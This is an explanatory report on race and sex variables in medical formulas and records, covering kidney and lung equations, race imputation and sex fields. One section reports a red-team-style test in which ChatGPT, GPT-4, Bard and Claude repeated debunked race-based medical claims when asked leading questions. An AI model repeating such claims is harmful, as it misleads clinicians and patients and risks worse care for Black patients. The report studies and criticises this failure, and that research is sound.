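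By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The average was therefore 2.4 years, so some people had lost far more than the median. When the rule took effect, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate among other candidates, who made up 69% of the total, did not change significantly, though it would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000 if all those kidneys had come from them. Rates in both groups then declined slowly and in parallel, which makes sense if the rule was a one-time correction for lost waiting time, as a kidney specialist told HCPLive.

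Candidates can regain waiting time only if the transplant system has registered them as Black, alone or with other races. HRSA, the federal agency that publishes the guidance, reasons that nobody else had a race-based calculation. This assumes that the laboratory and the transplant program recorded the same race. A patient regains no time if the laboratory applied the multiplier but the transplant program registered them only under another race.

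Removing race corrections has been slow. The transplant network did not remove donor race from its kidney quality score until October 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026). McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that US health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations were still urging nationwide use of race-free estimates in medication decisions.

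### Lung function

Spirometry, a lung function test, measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The laboratory compares the result with the value it expects from a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Many laboratories have also adjusted the expected value for race. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, from the American health policy research organization KFF, lists spirometry among race-based clinical tools.

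Suppose a Black man blows out 3.0 liters of air, and the laboratory would expect 4.0 from a white man of his age and height. His result is 75% of that expected value. If the laboratory lowers the expected value for Black men by 12%, to 3.52 liters, the same result becomes 85%. A doctor who treats anything under 80% as a sign of disease would investigate at 75% but send him home at 85%.

The kidney correction was meant to help estimate filtration rate from an indirect marker. The lung correction raises a different problem because it changes what counts as normal. If Black Americans have smaller lung volumes on average partly because they have breathed dirtier air or grown up poorer, a lower standard makes the resulting damage look normal. In *ATS is On a Mission to Take Race Out of Lung Function*, the American Thoracic Society now encourages laboratories to switch to the race-neutral GLI Global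 equations.

### Language models that repeat race-based medicine

Formulas remain in textbooks and on web pages after professional bodies withdraw them, and language models learn from both. In the summer of 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues tested whether language models repeat such outdated material (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). Four physicians wrote nine questions based on discredited formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among American medical trainees. The researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, for 45 answers per model. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

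All four models made such claims, but not on every topic:

- On kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes recommended using race and justified it with the muscle-mass theory. They did so even when the question didn't mention race.
- On lung capacity, every model gave race-free answers to a general question and race-based ones when the question specified a Black man or woman. GPT-4 put normal values 10–15% lower for Black people.
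- On skin, all four described differences in thickness between Black and white people that do not exist.
- On pain, GPT-4 correctly denied any difference in threshold all five times. Claude sometimes asserted a biological difference and named a pain receptor to support it.
- On brain size, all four correctly denied any difference.

In its answer about pain, Bard reported no racial difference in pain thresholds but suggested that some Black patients might hide pain because they thought they should "tough it out". This is a stereotype based on an unsupported generalization about culture, not biology, so a check for essentialism alone would have missed it. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) points out that physicians already undertreat Black patients' pain, so both stereotyping and essentialist claims could do damage.

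The test doesn't show how often doctors would have seen these claims in ordinary use. Some questions were leading, such as the request to "tell me about" differences in skin thickness, and Omiye and colleagues treated any harmful answer as notable, as testers do when they try to make a system fail. Five runs per question are also too few to estimate a rate.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. Its answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race contained no inappropriate claims and rejected false premises, although reviewers still found some of the behavior that Omiye and colleagues had reported. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, so how current models answer the nine questions is unknown. Newer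 papers such as *Same child, different risk* still cite the 2023 results as evidence about leading commercial models, but the results are no longer evidence about those models. The 2026 vignette studies don't show how current models would answer either, because a model that puts too many Black patients in its hypertension cases may still answer questions about skin correctly.

### Models that read race from X-rays

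A study by Gichoya and colleagues (2022) may look like the best evidence that race is biological. Their models learned to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms with the names removed. *Introducing the Team Card* (Modise, Alborzi Avanaki and colleagues, 2025) puts the accuracy at 80–99%, depending on the type of image. Strictly, this figure is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%. The models could still predict race when the researchers cropped or degraded the images, or accounted for body mass, breast density and the diseases present. Radiologists don't know which features of the images the models use.

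It is tempting to conclude that race must be a biological property after all. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. *A model can predict a patient's race from an X-ray.* This is true of the race that American patients report.
2. *An X-ray shows only the body, so the model must be detecting something in the body.* This is probably true in part, but an image also carries traces of the machine, its settings and the way staff positioned the patient. These can differ between groups if the groups tend to use different hospitals. The researchers ruled out several explanations, but they couldn't rule out every one without knowing what the models use.
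3. *If bodies differ between races, the difference is inborn.* This doesn't follow. Food, work, polluted air, old injuries and past medical treatment all leave marks on a body.
4. *If a model can sort people into groups by their bodies, the groups are natural ones.* This is the step that fails most clearly. Given enough measurements, a model could probably learn to tell people who grew up in Norway from people who grew up in Portugal, and nobody would conclude that nationality is a biological property.
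5. *Race therefore explains why some groups get certain diseases more often.* Even if races were natural groups, predicting someone's group would not reveal what makes the group ill.

The sorting step persuades people because 99% sounds like the detection of some essence that all members of a group share. But a model can reach such a score from many tiny differences, none of which separates the groups. Suppose an image contains $n$ independent measurements, and the two groups' averages on each differ by only 0.3 standard deviations, so that the groups overlap by 88%. The best possible model then ranks a random pair of patients correctly with probability

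$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one measurement, that is 58%. With 100, it is 98%.

The models also learned whatever categories the researchers gave them. The 1997 US standard classified an Egyptian American patient as white, while the 2024 standard classifies the same patient as Middle Eastern or North African. Two models trained on different standards would therefore have different correct answers for that patient's X-ray.

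Modise and colleagues call the models "autodidactic", which is misleading because the researchers supplied the racial labels and trained the models to predict them. Their worry about "unprompted racial inferences" is still reasonable. A model trained to find disease could pick up the same cues if they help it fit the data, and radiologists who can't see the cues would have trouble noticing. This is a reason to check a model's errors by race, whether the cues come from genes, living conditions or the X-ray machine.

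### The case for keeping race in some formulas

Some philosophers want to drop racial classification altogether. *The indispensability of race in medicine* names K. Anthony Appiah among them and says many scholars hope this will stop medicine from reifying race in genetic terms. The best argument against them is statistical and doesn't depend on essentialism. If two groups differ on average in something that a formula can't measure, leaving group membership out makes the formula wrong on average for at least one of them.

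The developers of the 2021 kidney equation compared several equations with direct measurements in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, to see how large the errors were and whom they affected. HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* (2021) reported the old equation's results, shown in the first row of the table below. The table gives the median error in the same units as the threshold of 20, and a minus sign means the equation made kidneys look worse than they were.

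| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race correction | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| 2009, correction left out | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Deleting the multiplier, as some American hospitals did, produced the largest error. European laboratories do something similar. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, their federation still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients, on the grounds that fewer Black people live in Europe. The error for Black Europeans may be smaller than the table suggests, because there is evidence that they need a smaller correction. But the small size of a group is a poor reason to accept a larger error for its members.

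The 2021 creatinine equation divides the error between Black patients and others, and whether this is fairer depends on the measure. The gap between the two groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6. But the share of estimates within 30% of the true value became almost equal, rising from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black patients and falling from 89.5% to 86.5% for others. These shares converged mostly because estimates became less accurate for people who are not Black.

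Overestimating or underestimating kidney function can each help or hurt the same person. The developers projected that the 2021 equation would raise the share of Black American adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, and lower it from 11.7% to 10.3% among everyone else. Black patients would be diagnosed and join the transplant list earlier. Some would also lose access to drugs that their kidneys could have tolerated, because doctors avoid those drugs when kidney function is low. Other patients would face the opposite risks.

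For kidneys, a good alternative to adjusting for race is to measure cystatin C, a protein that, like creatinine, builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Unlike creatinine, it gives estimates that don't depend on race or ancestry, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. Adding it to the 2021 equation almost eliminated the median error for Black patients. In *Cystatin C–Based Equation to Estimate GFR*, Pottel, Björk and colleagues left out both race and sex, and their equation was more accurate than the common ones in groups from Europe, the United States and Africa. However, the cystatin C test costs more than the creatinine test, and many laboratories don't offer it.

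In lung-function testing, nobody has a better marker to replace race. Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated that race-neutral equations would change the diagnosis of lung impairment for 12.5 million Americans. One type of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The same change could disqualify more Black applicants from jobs that require a lung test. The two sets of equations predicted symptoms, illness and death about equally well. Predictive accuracy therefore can't justify the race correction here, and the choice has to depend on who should get treatment, disability payments and jobs.

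Some race corrections make Black patients look less healthy. A common American calculator for heart disease gives Black patients a higher risk than others with the same test results, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. KFF presents this as possible overtreatment, but if the higher risk is real, leaving race out would deny some Black patients a useful drug. Including race can also make an AI model fairer. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a model of glaucoma progression whose error rates became more equal across groups in new populations when its developers included race and ethnicity. Race doesn't have to be biological to be useful in either case, because a racial label can predict illness by standing in for how people live and how others treat them.

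Medicine could use ancestry instead of race. KFF accepts that some diseases are more common in people with certain genetic ancestry. Race tracks broad continental ancestry fairly well in the United States, so KFF goes too far in saying that ancestry correlates poorly with racial categories, though this is true for many individuals. Where a particular gene raises the risk, a test for the gene is better than either label, but no such test exists for creatinine. A formula could scale its correction to each patient's ancestry. A quarter of the older multiplier's increase would have given Crowley a score of about 18 and a place on the list, but his doctors would have had to count his Black grandparents to work out that fraction, much as American race laws once did.

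## Race and ethnicity assigned without asking the patient

Hospitals that have dropped race from their kidney function equations still keep a race on file for most patients, and staff entered some of those labels without asking. A hospital can wrong a patient by assigning a race without asking, by recording a false one, or by giving the patient no way to correct it. The Dominican man whose doctor called him "African-American" was given a false label, probably without being asked, and his only remedy was to complain to the hospital.

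Each wrong can also occur without the others. If a woman with a Black father and a Korean mother fills in a form that allows only one race, the record is false even though she answered for herself. A man who truthfully ticked "white" at 20 may identify as Native American at 40, and the hospital wrongs him only if it won't let him change the entry. A clerk who looks at a patient and enters "Black" without asking may still record the patient's race correctly.

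### A correct guess

Katzman and colleagues would count a clerk's guess at a patient's race or ethnicity as denying her the ability to self-identify, even if the guess matches the answer she would have given and she can change the entry whenever she likes. They argue that membership in a social group shapes how other people treat someone and what they expect of that person. When a system imposes a label without a person's awareness or consent, they write, the person may feel deprived of a crucial part of their autonomy.

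The argument also needs the premise that people have a claim to take part in decisions that affect how others treat them. Recording a patient's race without asking differs from the classifying by sight that people do all day without permission. An entry in a medical record lasts for years, goes to other hospitals, and looks exactly like an answer the patient gave, whereas a stranger's impression usually ends with the encounter.

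The patient might also have preferred not to answer. Tsalidis and colleagues cite a survey in which 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving their race or ethnicity to a clerk or administrator. A guess, however accurate, denies the patient the choice not to answer and the chance to ask what the information is for. She had good reason to ask, because under the 2009 kidney equation a correct entry of "Black" could delay a patient's placement on the transplant list.

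If the label has no such consequences, a correct guess that the patient can easily change is a small wrong. The habit of guessing is worse, because the clerk will also guess for the next patient, and records are far less accurate for some groups than for others.

### How often the record and the patient disagree

In *Validity of Racial/Ethnic Classifications in Medical Records Data*, Moscou, Anderson and colleagues (2003) reported that 33% and 22% of respondents at two New York City clinics affiliated with Montefiore Medical Center identified differently from the race or ethnicity in the registration database. They called the study exploratory, and it is old, so the two percentages may not be typical. In *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, Proumen et al. found the wrong race in the records of 13% of their 117 patients and the wrong ethnicity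 in 6%.

A much higher figure comes from a New York City health system that served 2.5 million patients. Tsalidis and colleagues report that 66.5% of the patients who recorded their own race and ethnicity chose different categories from those in their records. But the system had no race or ethnicity on file for 57.9% of its patients, so part of the mismatch may come from blank fields rather than incorrect labels.

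For *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to the race and ethnicity that their households had reported to the Census Bureau. The clinics had no entry for 19.3% of these patients. Among patients with an entry in both sources, the two entries disagreed for 8.0%.

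| Race reported to the Census Bureau | Clinic had no entry | Clinic's entry differed, where it had one |
|---|---|---|
| White | 17.7% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 35.2% | 14% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 39.1% | 43% |

The result was even worse for multiracial patients. About 126,000 of them had an entry at their clinic, but only 640 were recorded as multiracial. In most other cases, the clinic had recorded one of the races that the household listed, so the entry was incomplete rather than plainly wrong. About 86% of the patients with a single race on file came from large practices with no multiracial patients in their records. These practices' software probably accepted only one race, so staff could not have recorded multiracial patients correctly even if they had asked every patient.

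The clinics' errors also overstated the overall share of patients who were white. Among patients whose clinic and Census Bureau entries disagreed, 66.7% were white in the clinics' records and 15.3% in the Census Bureau's.

The Census Bureau's data aren't a perfect standard, since one person answers for the whole household. Answers also change over time, and of 4.84 million people who appeared in more than one census between 2000 and 2020, 7.2% were recorded with a different race or ethnicity the next time. Some mismatches between the two sources therefore reflect a change of identity, a reworded question or a relative's opinion, and Ouyang and colleagues decline to call either source correct.

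Smaller studies that asked people directly found a similar pattern, with Native Americans among the worst affected. *Race and ethnicity comparing medical records to self reports* (West, Fletcher and Emmons) compared the two sources for 788 women. Of 817 labels, 758 matched, but the records correctly identified only one of 18 Native American women. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* summarizes a comparison of two sources of data on US veterans. The sources agreed for over 90% of Black and white patients, 65–85% of Asian, Hispanic and Pacific Islander patients, and 23% of Native Americans.

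Records can be unreliable for Black patients too. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which the records identified only 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black, but correctly classified 98.8% of people who were not Black.

Children depend on someone else to report their race and ethnicity. Gutman, Lion and colleagues (2023), in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, asked parents in a pediatric emergency department and found that the hospital had misidentified 56 of 206 children, including all 15 who were multiracial and not Hispanic. In Kansas City, *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* compared records with survey answers for 561 children. The survey identified 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, always together with another race or ethnicity,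 while the records identified six.

A patient's records can also conflict with one another, which researchers can detect without asking the patient. In the Michigan emergency departments, 1.7% of returning adults had a different race or ethnicity recorded on different visits. Counts in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity* (Salhi, Macy and colleagues, 2024) imply a rate of about 0.8% for adults whom the hospital first recorded as white and 38% for those it first recorded as multiracial. In England, *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* examined 19.6 million patients and found an entry that conflicted with the latest one for 1.1% of white patients, 14.6% of Black patients and 32.2% of patients in the "Mixed" category.

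### Guessing race from a surname and an address

When a record lists no race, researchers often impute it, meaning they infer it statistically from other data. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues published in 2008 and 2009. Analysts have applied it to lending, voting, evictions, insurance, taxation and health.

BISG needs two tables, both from the US census. One gives the racial makeup of everyone with a particular surname. The other gives the share of each racial group's members who live in a particular area, which can be as small as a city block. As *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets it out, the method combines the two with Bayes' rule:

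$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes the calculation as multiplying the two numbers for each race, then dividing each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with a particular surname are white and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 1 in 100,000 white Americans and 3 in 100,000 Black Americans. A Black American is therefore three times as likely as a white American to live there.

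| | Surname | Area (per 100,000) | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.8 = 0.33 |
| Black | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 |

Adding the address changes the estimate of the person's race from probably white to probably Black. The area could still have more white residents than Black ones, because there are far more white Americans than Black Americans overall.

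The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are independent within each race, so that among Asian Americans, for example, surname doesn't help predict where someone lives. That is often untrue. The tables put Vietnamese and Korean Americans in one group, but an Asian resident of a Vietnamese neighborhood is far more likely than other Asian Americans to have a Vietnamese surname. Marriage causes another problem, because a woman who takes her husband's surname is assigned the race probabilities for that name.

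*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG is about 85% accurate for Florida voters. An overall figure like this can hide very poor results for minorities. In a population that is 80% white, a method that correctly classifies 95% of white people but only 45% of everyone else is still 85% accurate overall. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tested the method on voter files and found that it was consistently less accurate for small groups. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) identifies the census tables as one cause, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames.

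Ouyang and colleagues note that the widely used 2010 surname tables still combine Pacific Islanders with Asian Americans in a category from 1977. The method therefore can't label anyone a Pacific Islander, although this is one of the groups whose race is most often missing.

Refinements to BISG include adding first names, or using voter files to learn which surnames are common in which areas. Even a perfectly accurate version would not settle whether patients consent to being classified. If the Dominican patient has a common Spanish surname, BISG would probably have classed him as Hispanic, which matches how he identifies. His doctor classed him incorrectly even after meeting him, but in both cases the classification is made without asking him.

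### Race inferred from clinical notes

Models can also infer race from a patient's notes, as they can from X-rays, even when no one intends them to. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied over four million nursing notes on about 58,000 patients in Boston and New York who had reported their race as Black or white. They deleted every explicit mention of race that they found, including words such as "Creole", then trained models to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

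Given notes from a random Black patient and a random white patient, the best model correctly identified the Black patient 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York. Forty-two physicians couldn't accurately tell patients' race from the same notes. The models still did better than chance after the researchers removed the most revealing words from the Boston notes.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others came from what nurses noticed or chose to write. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness strongly predicted that a patient was white. Nurses should record these signs in everyone, but they may be missing them on darker skin. Nurses also wrote "very difficult" or "very demanding" more often about Black patients. One model changed its prediction from Black to white when the researchers added a sentence that called the patient's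 family "loving and caring".

When a model infers a patient's race without recording it, the patient has no entry to dispute. Leaving the race field blank out of respect for patients doesn't prevent this inference. The inference can still affect treatment. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues found that models trained on the redacted notes reproduced existing racial biases in treatment decisions.

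### Whether hospitals need imputation

A serious argument for guessing patients' race on purpose is that nobody can tell whether a hospital treats groups unequally without knowing who belongs to them. When race is missing for a fifth of patients, or for more than half, a hospital can drop those patients from the comparison or estimate their race.

Dropping patients with no recorded race distorts the result because they differ from the rest. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, 7.1% of the white patients with no race on file had type 2 diabetes, compared with 12.4% of the patients whom clinics had recorded as white. Pacific Islanders had a diabetes rate 1.4 percentage points above that of white patients when race was taken from the clinics' records, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 5.5 points when race was taken from Census Bureau records, so a clinic that relied on its own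 records could have missed a large health disparity.

The same example shows the limits of imputation, since BISG can't identify Pacific Islanders. Linking to census data revealed the gap because people had answered a question about their race. Few hospitals have that option. Ouyang and colleagues worked inside the Census Bureau's secure computer system, without asking the patients for individual consent.

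Imputation can also make unequal treatment look milder than it is. Suppose doctors undertreat pain in 30% of Black patients and 20% of white patients. If one in five people labeled Black is really white, and one in ten labeled white is really Black, the rates become

$$0.8 \times 30\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 28\%$$

$$0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 21\%$$

Misclassification has shrunk the measured gap from 10 points to 7. *STRATA* warns that this can happen even when overall accuracy is high, so a hospital could wrongly conclude that it has no problem. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. BISG identifies Black people most easily in mostly Black areas. If the hospitals there are worse, the people it labels Black will have received worse care, on average, than Black patients overall.

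Analysts can avoid some of these errors by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning each patient a single race. If 300 patients share the surname and area in the example above, about 200 of them are Black, so labeling all 300 "Black" mislabels about 100. Counting each patient as two-thirds Black and one-third white gets the totals right without giving any individual a false identity. Comparisons of treatment can still be biased under this method.

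Inferring a patient's race also raises a privacy objection, because it can expose someone who deliberately left the question blank. CDT (2024), a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, covers both asking people for demographic data and inferring it. It stresses that such data has long been misused against vulnerable communities, so handling it carefully is as important as the method of measurement.

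These objections leave room for imputing race to compare groups when patients' answers are missing and the groups are large enough for the method to identify. They apply much more strongly to copying the most likely race into a patient's record, where a clinician or a model's developer would take it for the patient's own answer. Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to find out whether their race data were imputed and to tell the people who use their systems.

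### When appearance matters more than identity

For some questions, the patient's own answer is the wrong standard for judging other labels, though it has been the standard so far. A doctor who gives Black patients less pain relief is responding to the race he perceives, which may differ from how the patient identifies.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race has several related dimensions, and that researchers should measure the one that fits their question. They adapt their list of dimensions from the sociologist Wendy Roth.

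| Dimension | How researchers measure it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classification | Choice from a fixed list | Disease rates, population change |
| Observed race | Someone else's judgment | Discrimination, provision of health care |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
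| Phenotype | Skin color, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

Choosing the wrong measure of race or ethnicity can hide discrimination. Suppose doctors undertreat pain in 30% of the patients they see as Black and 20% of everyone else. Of 1,000 patients who call themselves Hispanic, 100 look Black to the doctors. A comparison based on self-reported ethnicity would find 21% of the Hispanic patients undertreated, and researchers could easily attribute the extra percentage point to chance, even though doctors undertreated 30 of the 100 patients they saw as Black.

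The physician's note about the Dominican patient is useful evidence for this purpose because it records how the person treating him saw him. This doesn't justify guessing at the registration desk, since a clerk's impression may differ from the doctor's. The race field also doesn't show whether an entry came from the patient or from a clerk, and a field that mixes patients' answers with clerks' impressions can't reliably measure either. Hanna and colleagues found the same uncertainty in the best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness, over a program that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The ProPublica reporters who accused the program of racial bias had used race labels from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of them told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people.

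BISG estimates how people classify their own race and ethnicity, because its tables come from census answers. A surname can influence how strangers see someone, but BISG doesn't measure that perception either.

The reflected-race question is more promising because it captures appearance while letting the patient answer, though people can misjudge how others see them. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting several measures where possible.

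Self-reported race can also depend on discrimination. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison became more likely to report a darker racial category, while people who had risen in status became more likely to report a lighter one. If worse treatment leads some people to change their answer, self-reported race is partly a result of the inequality that researchers want it to explain. Patients should still be able to choose the race listed in their record, but researchers who study discrimination need a separate record of how others perceived the patient's race and who made that judgment.

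## Sex and gender fields in health records

The sex field in a health record has the same weakness as the race field, because people use one entry to answer different questions. Laboratories use it to choose normal ranges, insurers check it against policies, and receptionists may use it to choose between "Mr." and "Ms." *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022) points out that the entry can mean any of four things. The field still looks more dependable than the race field because hospitals almost always fill it in.

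| What the entry may be | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | Usually a look at the newborn's genitals |
| Legal sex | A birth certificate, passport or driver's license, which may disagree with one another |
| Administrative gender | Whatever the hospital uses for purposes such as billing |
| Gender identity | The patient's own sense of their gender |

For most patients, the sex assigned at birth, the sex on the insurance policy, the sex on the passport and the patient's gender identity all agree, so it makes no difference which one the hospital recorded. They can disagree for transgender patients, whose gender identity differs from their sex assigned at birth. For example, if a trans man who was recorded as female at birth has changed his passport but not his insurance policy, "F" is correct for his birth and billing, while "M" is correct for his passport and identity.

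The meaning of the sex entry can also change within one hospital's data. Albert and Delano suggest that before records had a field for gender identity, many trans patients may have changed the sex entry to improve their chances of respectful treatment. Whether they could depended on local rules, which also changed. A researcher who downloads 20 years of records therefore can't tell which rule applied to each "M".

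### Binary, static and concordant

Health records would need only one field for sex and gender if both were binary, static and concordant, as medicine has traditionally assumed. Binary means that everyone is either male or female, and either a man or a woman. Static means that the label given at birth stays correct for life. Concordant means that everyone labeled male at birth is a man and everyone labeled female is a woman.

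Each assumption is false for some patients. Nonbinary people don't identify simply as men or as women, some people's gender changes over time, and trans people's gender doesn't match the label they were given at birth. Intersex people have chromosomes, gonads or anatomy that don't fit the usual pattern for either sex. Albert and Delano cite estimates that 1.7% to 4% of people are intersex, but the number depends heavily on the definition. In *How Common Is Intersex?* (2002), Leonard Sax counted only people with ambiguous genitals or with chromosomes that don't match their outward sex, and arrived at 0.018%, about a hundredth of the lower estimate.

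Treating sex as static also causes problems for patients who are neither trans nor intersex. Women before and after menopause have the same "F" in their records but very different estrogen levels, so the "F" doesn't reliably indicate their hormone levels.

A menu that offers only "male" and "female" erases nonbinary patients from the data and denies them the ability to self-identify, since neither option describes them. It also reifies the two categories. Because the software accepts nothing else, anyone who later analyzes the data will find that every patient fits one of them.

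### Three errors in machine learning research

Albert and Delano name three errors that researchers make with these fields. One is *sex confusion*, the failure to work out what "sex" means in a particular dataset. Their example is a 2018 model by Lundberg and colleagues that warns anesthesiologists when a patient's blood oxygen may fall during surgery. The model uses the sex entry as an input, but Lundberg's team did not fully analyze what the entry meant. Albert and Delano found no sign that this affected the most important predictors. They could check this only because the model shows which inputs drive its warnings, which many models don't do.

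*Sex obsession* is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the variable that matters for most purposes. Pelletier and colleagues (2015) wanted to measure gender separately from sex in patients who developed acute heart disease early in life, but they built their gender score by combining several characteristics to predict each patient's sex. In effect, they treated sex as the right answer and gender as an approximation to it. The scores varied widely among men and among women, so sex was a poor substitute for the score even on the researchers' own results.

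*Sex/gender slippage* means using the two terms interchangeably. Walsh and colleagues (2017) predicted suicide attempts from records at Vanderbilt, an American medical center, and reported that "gender" was a significant predictor. Vanderbilt only began collecting gender identity in 2017, so the researchers had almost certainly used the sex field. This matters because trans people have a much higher risk of suicide, which a model with only "M" and "F" can't detect.

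These errors can affect care, for example when models look for patients who might need PrEP to prevent HIV infection. A 2019 model by Marcus and colleagues had male sex among its six most predictive features, and identified none of the HIV cases among patients recorded as female. Some of those patients may have been trans women, and other trans women were probably recorded as male. The researchers could not check how well the model worked by gender identity, because too few trans patients in their data had a new HIV diagnosis. An earlier model by Krakower and colleagues did not use a binary sex variable, which was probably possible because its data came from Fenway Health, a Boston organization that specializes in care for gay, bisexual and trans patients.

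*Sex Trouble* is an opinion piece that relies on selected examples, so it can't establish how common the errors are. Its broadest finding is still hard to dismiss. Albert and Delano could not find a single machine learning paper on health records that explained how the hospital had collected the sex data.

### Scales that need to know the user's sex

*This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examines a "smart" bathroom scale from the company Withings that reports how much of a person's weight is fat. The scale can't measure fat directly, so it sends a weak current through the body and measures the resistance, which is lower in people with more lean tissue because muscle contains a lot of salty water. An equation then estimates body fat from the resistance and the person's height, weight, age and sex.

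Withings keeps its equation secret, but researchers have published others of the same type. One by Kyle and colleagues (2001), in *Single Prediction Equation for Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis*, estimates lean mass in kilograms as

$$-4.104 + 0.518\,\frac{\text{height}^2}{\text{resistance}} + 0.231 \times \text{weight} + 0.130 \times \text{reactance} + 4.229\ [\text{if male}]$$

Body composition is estimated from electrical measurements, including reactance, and a sex setting. For a person who weighs 70 kilograms, switching the setting from "female" to "male" raises estimated lean mass by 4.2 kilograms and lowers estimated body fat by 6 percentage points.

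A nonbinary user has no correct setting to choose. The paper argues that adding a third option to the menu wouldn't help, because the equation has only two values and nobody has fitted a third. Men and women also have reason to doubt the result, because the 4.2 kilograms is an average difference between the men and women in one study, and an individual may be far from the average for their sex. The paper calls this kind of design algorithmic exclusion.

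### A kidney score on both sides of the threshold

A wrong reading on a bathroom scale is mostly an annoyance, but the equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function works in much the same way. The 2021 version dropped race and kept sex. It divides a man's creatinine by 0.9 and a woman's by 0.7, and multiplies a woman's result by 1.012. For a person of 40 with a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per deciliter, the two settings give

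$$\text{male:}\quad 142 \times \left(\tfrac{1.4}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{40} \approx 142 \times 0.588 \times 0.780 \approx 65$$

$$\text{female:}\quad 142 \times \left(\tfrac{1.4}{0.7}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{40} \times 1.012 \approx 142 \times 0.435 \times 0.780 \times 1.012 \approx 49$$

An estimated kidney function score (eGFR) that stays below 60 for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. The same blood sample can therefore indicate disease if the patient is recorded as female but not if recorded as male. For such a sample, "male" gives a score 34% higher than "female", a difference more than twice the effect of the old race correction. Recorded sex also affects when patients qualify for the transplant waiting list. A 40-year-old reaches the threshold score of 20 at a creatinine of 2.94 mg/dL if recorded as female and 3.75 mg/dL if recorded as male.

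Equations that estimate kidney function from creatinine include a sex term because men have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. Hormone therapy changes muscle mass, so it is unclear which setting suits a trans patient. Krupka and colleagues (2022) pooled earlier studies in *The Effect of Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy on Measures of Kidney Function*. After a year on testosterone, trans men's creatinine had risen by an average of 0.15 mg/dL. After a year of feminizing treatment, trans women's had fallen by an average of 0.05 mg/dL, which could be due to chance. None of the studies measured filtration directly, so it is unknown whether kidney function had changed or only muscle mass.

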